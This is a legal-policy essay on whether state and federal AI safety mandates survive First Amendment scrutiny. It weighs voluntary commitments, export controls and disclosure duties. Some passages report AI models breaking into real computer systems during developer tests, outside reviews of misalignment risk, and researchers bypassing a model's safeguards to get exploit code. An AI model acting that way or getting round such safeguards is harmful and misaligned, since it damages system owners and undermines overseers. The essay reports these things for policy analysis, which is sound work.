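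Mythos Preview is probably the best example of a company withholding a model without being ordered to. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the public and let only a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government test it. In June it released Fable 5, essentially the same model with added safeguards. Anthropic alone decided when to withhold the model and when the safeguards were good enough.

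### What the scorecards measure

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

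Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies together earned about 8 of 48 possible points. Eleven of them earned none.

A state should be careful with that figure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly did not develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models anyway. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, since they might have taken the same steps without them.

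The score for weight security, like the low use of the opt-out in *Playboy*, has more than one possible explanation. Companies might have poor security, or they might just be keeping their practices secret as companies ordinarily do, so the score is weak evidence for a duty to protect weights. It is much better evidence that outsiders cannot tell what companies do, which supports a duty to let an auditor or an official inspect their practices.

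The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes a broader AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and none of the seven companies got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. These grades compare companies with what the experts think they should do, which may be more than the companies promised. A challenger would also point out that an advocacy group chose what to grade. The index is still useful for showing how much companies differ, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism.

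### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Reviewers who see a company's internal documents can answer questions that can't be answered from a scorecard. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals of their own. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

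A challenger could cite this review to emphasize the low risk. The state would reply that protection based on a model's limited abilities will disappear as models improve, and that the reviewers were not confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review is limited as evidence because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers judged the company's reasoning without checking its facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

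METR had much better access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it might help other developers. That commercial concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves legislators with a conclusion they cannot check.

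Some of the most useful evidence against voluntary frameworks comes from Anthropic's own disclosures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in only when it was assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

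A challenger could fairly say that Anthropic found and published these problems without a court order. But the company found the fourth break-in because it was preparing for outside review. An incident-reporting duty would not have been enough, since a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The episode better supports an audit requirement like Illinois's.

The state would also have to show that its auditors would be more independent than METR. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic, and keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows. A law can solve the last problem by making access compulsory, but it cannot quickly create skilled auditors without close social ties to the companies.

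### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also weaken a promise before it has to keep it. In a complaint reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's safety framework dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed flexibility. He also listed steps it had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, such as delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53.

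Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could therefore lower its standards in that case without breaking a promise, and a study that counted only broken promises would miss the change.

Developers' record of rewriting their voluntary commitments supports a duty with fixed minimum standards much better than it supports SB 53. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it explains why, so California cannot easily argue that the law prevents this.

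Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, called a frontier compliance framework, with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. A challenger could cite this as a sign that mandates make companies promise less, because companies include only what they are sure to achieve in a document that a state can enforce. The state would then need to show that companies still follow their more ambitious frameworks, or that modest enforceable promises protect the public better than ambitious voluntary ones.

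### How each side would use the record

Governments have tried voluntary commitments since 2023, so a state defending a frontier mandate is in a better position than Massachusetts was in *McCullen*. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks but found that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. That finding would be more persuasive in court if figures supported it.

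If companies keep their voluntary safety commitments, a challenger can argue that the state does not need to compel what they already do. But their compliance also weakens any claim that the duty is burdensome. If a developer already tests every model for weapons knowledge, a law requiring the same tests adds little more than paperwork and the risk of a fine. The state should not rely too heavily on this point, because a law that would not change what companies do would not protect anyone. It needs to identify companies that would do less without the law, or explain why those that comply today might stop.

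Under strict scrutiny, comparing a mandate with a voluntary framework is unusually simple if the mandate requires the same tests that companies have promised to run. A state-enforced mandate should do at least as much as the promise for companies that would have kept it, and it also covers the rest. A voluntary framework has an advantage like that of the filters in *Ashcroft* only if it attracts foreign developers beyond the state's reach.

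Voluntary commitments can leave a serious risk even when most companies keep them. If a dozen companies make the same promise and each has a 95% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, there is about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) that at least one breaks it. One careless release could cause a catastrophe, especially if the model's weights are open. The state would still have to show that its mandate does better, since companies sometimes break laws too. If the law raised each company's chance of complying to 99%, the chance of at least one failure would fall to about 11%.

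A challenger could propose better promises, much like the better-publicized opt-out in *Playboy*, and probably would not defend the existing ones as they are. It could use the design from Wang and colleagues, who recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, match each company's role and let the public verify what companies did. The government could add incentives, for example by buying AI services only from companies that sign. The state's best response is that companies could still refuse to sign, or withdraw when the promise becomes expensive.

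### Companies that never signed, and rivals that did

xAI is not among the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, although it later signed the ones from Seoul. METR's access to companies has depended on their consent too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents acting on their own inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies that took part. A state does not need to prove that companies outside such efforts are careless. It needs to show that a voluntary framework gives officials no way to find out.

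Competition puts pressure on companies that do sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals while the public gains little. OpenAI employee Leo Gao said that "we must coordinate to slow down." An agreement among competitors to delay their products might also raise antitrust problems, which a statute could avoid.

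Anthropic's recent pauses show how far one company will go by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage shared on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

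A developer would present these pauses as proof that companies can restrain themselves even when it is expensive. Amodei believes such examples start a "race to the top", because job candidates and customers reward responsible companies and competitors then copy those companies. He reports that other companies almost always become more interested in a safety practice after a few candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. But his evidence is his own recruiting experience, and the practices he has in mind may cost a competitor much less than a delay of several weeks.

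The pauses help the state more because Anthropic chose their length and can end them at any time, and outsiders cannot easily confirm that it is not training a model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, responded to earlier slowdowns by telling Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's similar view that a longer pause would require all the leading companies to take part and show that they had slowed.

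Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit the pace of AI development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas. A state could cite this as an admission by a leading developer that voluntary commitments are not enough. A rival would answer that Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its competitors bear the same costs. That interest is a fair reason to discount Amodei's opinion, but it also confirms that a company acting alone bears costs its competitors avoid.

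### When a request carries a threat

Federal officials seemed to endorse the voluntary approach in June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order in the Federal Register, directed agencies to design a framework through which developers could share certain models with the government for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the section on this framework authorized mandatory licensing. The Next Web reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. A challenger could cite this choice as an official judgment that the milder measure was good enough, like the commission report that preferred filters in *Ashcroft*.

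The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so it is no substitute for a law about biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. The government also stopped relying on cooperation on June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

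When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, the Trump administration asked it to begin with a small group of customers, and the company agreed. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials would approve customers case by case and that their criteria were unclear. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

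The Supreme Court explained in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) when a request like this becomes unconstitutional. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that the NRA could sue. Officials may criticize a speaker and try to persuade others to agree, but they may not threaten penalties to punish or suppress speech. Courts look at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

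The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 was voluntary. The government had power over OpenAI, because it had just cut off the models of a competitor, Anthropic. HSF Kramer calls the review process "not-so 'voluntary'" for this reason, and the analysis firm RANE describes OpenAI as acting under pressure. But no public evidence shows that anyone threatened the company. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. OpenAI presented the preview as the quickest way to a broad release, which is consistent with either a sensible partnership or having little choice.

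Vullo was also accused of punishing an organization for its views, while the officials in this case were worried about hacking. That difference might make a court more lenient, but it would not decide the case if releasing a model is protected speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint even though the commission could not ban a book itself. Approving an AI model's customers one at a time, with no published criteria, deadline or judge, would look similar if it were backed by a threat.

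OpenAI has shown no sign of wanting to sue, and its customers might struggle to. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users could not challenge federal pressure on platforms because they failed to show that the platforms had removed their posts because of that pressure rather than their own policies. A customer who lost access to GPT-5.6 would have a better case on causation, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request.

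If companies cooperate only because they fear retaliation, a challenger cannot offer that cooperation as a less restrictive alternative, because it would amount to an unwritten approval system with fewer protections for developers than a statute that follows *Freedman*. The state cannot treat it as a fair test of voluntary measures either. Both sides would do better to rely on promises that companies made before June 2026, or to show from internal records that a later promise was not prompted by a threat.

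## Export controls as an alternative to domestic duties

A developer could also propose that the government keep advanced AI away from foreign adversaries and impose no duties on developers at home. The United States already restricts exports of advanced computer chips for this reason. An export control seems to burden mostly people abroad, but Americans also lost access to two of Anthropic's models when the Commerce Department applied one to them in June 2026.

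### What an export control can cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who needs a license to export products and technology with both civilian and military uses. For AI, it could require a license at four points.

| What needs a license | Whom it stops | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Foreign developers that want to train or run models | Controls on sales to China since 2022 |
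| Model weights | Foreigners who would run their own copy | No general control in force |
| Remote access to a model | Foreigners who use it over the internet | Disputed |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who ask for them | Untested |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a rule that treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. A control on weights would therefore stop a developer from sharing them with many of its own researchers.

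BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed a general control on the weights of some advanced models, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation."

BIS can still act against one company at a time by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment. BIS had mostly used these letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

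### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On the same day, it gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a few organizations that defend computer systems (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

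On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before it could provide either model to any foreign country or foreign person, including one living in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

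On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

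Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

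### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal doubt is whether BIS can control remote access to AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A user who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but does not receive the model's weights.

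Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign company can collect enough answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds a similar risk in ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary for using hacking software. But that would justify controlling those answers, not every conversation a foreigner has with the model.

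Lutnick's letter was also broader than the authorities it cited. One concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered Canadians too. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology but requires consultation and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had skipped those steps. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed Lutnick's letter and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

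Despite these doubts, a challenger could still propose export controls as an alternative to a federal mandate, because Congress could grant the missing authority. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

### What courts held about exporting code

Three lawsuits in the 1990s challenged export controls on encryption software, which the government feared would help foreign enemies hide their messages. Philip Karn wanted to export a diskette containing source code that already appeared in a published book. The State Department allowed export of the book but classified the diskette as a defense article. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the classification.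 Both sides agreed that Karn could still raise constitutional claims, but the judge found the control content-neutral and upheld it under the *O'Brien* test. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the government had changed the rules.

Daniel Bernstein was more successful, though only for a few months. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish the program or the paper describing it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on scientific expression. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred the application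 to the president, and applicants could not challenge a denial in court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

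Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code but might need a license for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court indicated that intermediate scrutiny would apply and that national security could outweigh the right to publish. It did not decide whether the export rules were valid, because they had changed by then.

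Of these rulings, only *Junger*'s holding on source code still binds other courts, and it binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. It would be more helpful to a developer seeking to publish training code than to one seeking to publish weights, because people cannot read weights.

The reasoning in *Bernstein* could still persuade a judge who thinks access to a model is protected. Lutnick's letter set no deadline, gave no criteria for granting a license and did not require the government to justify its decisions to a judge. A developer that objects to pre-deployment approval would therefore gain little by proposing the same kind of licensing under export control law.

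### Whether an export control is milder

Chip controls burden speech the least, since selling a processor expresses nothing. A control on model weights would hardly affect a company that keeps them on its own servers, except by restricting its foreign employees' access. But it could amount to a publication ban for a developer of open-weight models, because anyone abroad can download what the developer posts. At the time of Junger's case, posting encryption code online counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. Current regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so a control on open weights might need an exception to that exemption.

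Controls on remote access are the hardest to compare with a mandate. In principle they don't restrict Americans, and foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, as the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020). But foreigners living in the United States do have speech rights, and the June order covered those without permanent residence. It also cut off access for every American for more than two weeks.

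Better identity checks could have prevented the worldwide shutdown. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. But such checks would require every American to prove their legal status before using a chatbot. In *Ashcroft*, the Court preferred filters partly because they let adults read without identifying themselves.

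Whether an export control is less restrictive depends on the duty it would replace. SB 53 does not block access to any model, so an export control that did would burden more speech. But an export control could be less restrictive than a state or federal ban on releasing a dangerous model, because Americans could still use the model if identity checks worked well enough to limit the control to foreign users.

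In June, the government also used export controls to obtain domestic safeguards, which makes it harder to treat the controls as a substitute for domestic duties. Anthropic strengthened its filter while the controls were in force. When they ended, it promised officials expanded access to future models and safeguards before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's order on sharing models voluntarily. A developer that proposed using export controls this way would be proposing a safety mandate without a statute.

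### Dangers that never cross a border

Frontier mandates aim to prevent catastrophes whoever causes them, but an export control does not stop an American from misusing an American model. The Palm Springs bomber, for example, lived in California. Export controls also do not prevent accidents or a model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during the company's own tests, with no foreign user involved.

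An export control is also weak protection against theft. It bars a company from sending weights abroad without a license, but a hacker who steals them will ignore that requirement. A duty to secure the weights makes theft harder.

However, a state facing strict scrutiny cannot win just by pointing to these gaps. Under the *Ashcroft* majority's approach, an export control could miss every domestic offender and still prevent more harm overall than a domestic duty. Suppose that foreigners make 70 of every 100 attempts to misuse an American model and Americans make 30. If a control on access keeps out 90% of the foreign misusers, it stops 63 attempts. A duty to add safeguards covers all 100 attempts but stops only 50 if the safeguards fail half the time.

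The comparison would change if foreign misusers could easily borrow an American's account. If the control kept out only 60% of them, it would stop 42 attempts, fewer than the safeguards would. The government therefore needs evidence on who misuses models, how well the safeguards work and how easily people get around identity checks. It should also include accidents and loss of control in the law's stated purpose, as California did, because an export control would prevent few if any of them.

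### Models from abroad

Domestic duties also have a gap, because people may be able to download a capable foreign model. Foreign websites raised the same problem for COPA in *Ashcroft*. A developer could similarly argue that withholding its model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help from a Chinese one.

The June episode gives this argument some support. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model it tested could also produce the same code to exploit one of them. If that is right, keeping foreigners from using Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the House members had raised much the same question when they asked Commerce whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability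 that worried the department.

The comparison with *Ashcroft* is incomplete, though. A household filter could block a foreign website, but a control on American exports cannot stop an American from downloading a foreign model. The domestic mandate doesn't address that danger either, so the gap gives export controls no advantage. A court could still strike down the mandate because of it, since the government must show that its law reduces the danger it targets.

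Domestic duties are easier to justify when American models are well ahead. If open models trail the leading closed ones by several months, withholding a dangerous model gives hospitals and utilities that long to prepare. Some duties, such as keeping a model from escaping its developer's control, remain useful even after foreign models catch up, because the availability of a Chinese model that anyone can download does not make such an escape less dangerous.

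California's exclusion for public information is poorly drafted for this problem because it does not cover information available only from other AI models. An American model could therefore count as dangerous for giving help that a free Chinese model also gives. A legislature could instead ask how much a model adds to what is already available, including from other AI models. Anthropic has proposed a similar measure for judging the severity of a bypass of a model's safeguards.

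Chip controls are the only export controls that directly address foreign models, because they make those models harder to train. Chinese developers have still released capable models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch urged Congress to "close the loopholes" in the controls. S&P Global reports that by mid-July BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Even if perfectly enforced, the controls would not address a dangerous model trained in California.

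### An alternative that a state cannot adopt

California, New York and Illinois cannot run their own export control systems, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. A state that required licenses for foreigners to use AI models would probably lose in court for similar reasons.

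The Supreme Court does not seem to have decided whether a challenger can defeat a state law by pointing to an alternative that only Congress could adopt. The better answer is that a challenger cannot, because the test is whether the government that passed the law could have reached its goal by less restrictive means. In *Reno*, *Playboy* and *Ashcroft*, Congress had passed the challenged laws and could have adopted the alternatives itself. In *McCullen*, the federal law that counted against Massachusetts was one the state could have copied. If hypothetical federal laws counted, a state could lose because Congress had failed to act, even though that inaction may be why the state passed its law.

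A federal measure already in force may have solved much of the problem that a safety mandate addresses. In *Brown*, the video game case, the industry's own rating system already helped parents control what their children bought, and the Supreme Court thought the remaining gap was too small to justify California's law. A developer could make the same argument about federal export controls if they were keeping dangerous models from most people who would misuse them. But it could not make that argument about access to models after June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the only such control.

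Congress can authorize any export control that a challenger might propose, so it could not defend a frontier mandate of its own by arguing that the alternative is outside its power. It would have to show that the mandate prevents more harm than the export control would. The Remote Access Security Act could make this harder, because a challenger could then point to an alternative that Congress had already approved.

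## Disclosure duties as the milder option and as a target

A developer facing a substantive duty could propose that the state require it only to publish what it knows about its models' risks. Courts have often named disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to a ban, because it adds to what the public hears rather than restricting it. But a disclosure duty makes a company say things it might not otherwise say, and businesses have recently persuaded courts to block several such duties. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so a state that requires publication instead of approval may still have to defend its law.

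### From advertising bans to required facts

After the fuel shortages of the 1970s, New York's utility regulator barred electric companies from advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). The Court suggested that the regulator could instead have required the advertisements to include facts about the efficiency and cost of the service.

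The ruling also set the usual test for commercial speech (roughly, speech about a business transaction), which is a form of intermediate scrutiny. If the speech is truthful and concerns a lawful activity, the state must have a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. In 1989, the Court explained that the last requirement calls only for a reasonable fit, not the least restrictive means.

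Courts can review required disclosures under an even easier test. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court refused to strike down such a duty merely because the state could conceivably achieve its purpose another way, so a developer would gain little by naming alternatives under this test.

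Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that most disclosure laws survive once a court applies *Zauderer*, but that judges disagree about when to apply it. Some apply it to many kinds of factual disclosure, others would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements, and a third group avoids the question by upholding the law under the stricter *Central Hudson* test.

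### When the state can publish the facts itself

North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their collections over the past year had reached charities. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement. A donor who heard a low figure might close the door before the fundraiser could explain it. The Court said the state could instead publish the detailed financial reports it already made fundraisers file, and prosecute fundraisers who lied.

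A developer could similarly offer to send its test results to the state and let officials publish them. The developer would then not have to address the public, but it would still have to speak under a reporting duty, because the state cannot publish facts it has not been given.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned the state's services, not the clinics', and partly because abortion is a controversial topic. It held that the duty would fail even intermediate scrutiny, since California could run its own information campaign. The state said it had tried one, but that many eligible women still had not enrolled. Citing *Playboy*,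 the Court answered that a weak response did not prove a campaign could not work.

The Court also struck down a rule requiring unlicensed clinics to disclose that they had no license, even assuming that *Zauderer* applied. A clinic with a two-word billboard would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. But the Court said it was not questioning the legality of familiar health and safety warnings or disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

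Lower courts have since had to decide whether scientific disagreement makes a warning controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. But in 2023, it rejected California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because, according to Hall Approved's *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, California had less burdensome ways to convey its message than making companies do it. In September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked New Mexico's label for products made with the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*. A state would therefore be unwise to write its own danger label for AI models, and SB 53 does not contain one.

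### Risk reports and state-chosen topics

Any federal appeal over SB 53 would go to the Ninth Circuit, which has ruled on five similar California and Oregon laws since August 2024. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it considered a California law that required online businesses to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses give opinions about other people's speech. It held that the duty "falls well short" of passing, as quoted in the Reporters Committee's *NetChoice v. Bonta ruling*. The court said the state could instead have encouraged voluntary filters, educated families or enforced existing criminal laws. The reports were confidential, but that did not change the outcome.

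About three weeks later, the court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) on a law that made large social media companies report to California's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to say whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and three other categories, and how many posts it had flagged in each. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day. The trial judge had thought the law would probably pass under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny and ordered the judge to block the category reports. AEI, a think tank that welcomed the ruling, cites the reversal as proof that the choice of test matters.

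The court suggested that California could have required a company to disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of speech, without defining them, or to provide a sample of removed posts, without explaining the removals. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objects that the court admitted these options might be unconstitutional too, in which case they are not alternatives. That objection seems right, because a state cannot be at fault for failing to choose a measure it had no power to adopt.

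By contrast, the Ninth Circuit upheld a reporting requirement for drug prices in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires manufacturers to explain price increases of 10% or more on drugs that cost at least $100 a month, and to report costs, revenue and profit. They send the reports to a state agency, which posts them online but may withhold trade secrets. The court held that the reports were commercial speech and that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea partly dissented because he thought the duty to explain pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech.

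partoftheappeal, in *What you don't know can hurt you*, a legal newsletter, reads *Stolfi* as applying strict scrutiny to government reports only if a company has to make a political or ideological statement. That would explain why the price reports survived and the reports on hate speech did not. PhRMA (2026), the industry group that lost, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

### xAI and its training data

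*xAI v. Bonta* is the closest of these cases to frontier AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data that covers at least 12 topics. The topics include where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day, it published a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets.

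Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains how he reached that result:

- The law requires developers to address the public directly, not to report to the government. Under *Stolfi*, he reasoned, strict scrutiny generally applies to such a duty unless the speech is commercial.
- The speech probably is commercial, because it helps people compare AI models that they might buy or use.
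- Intermediate scrutiny therefore applies. Bernal rejected xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he thought the record was too thin to say whether California had required more than necessary.

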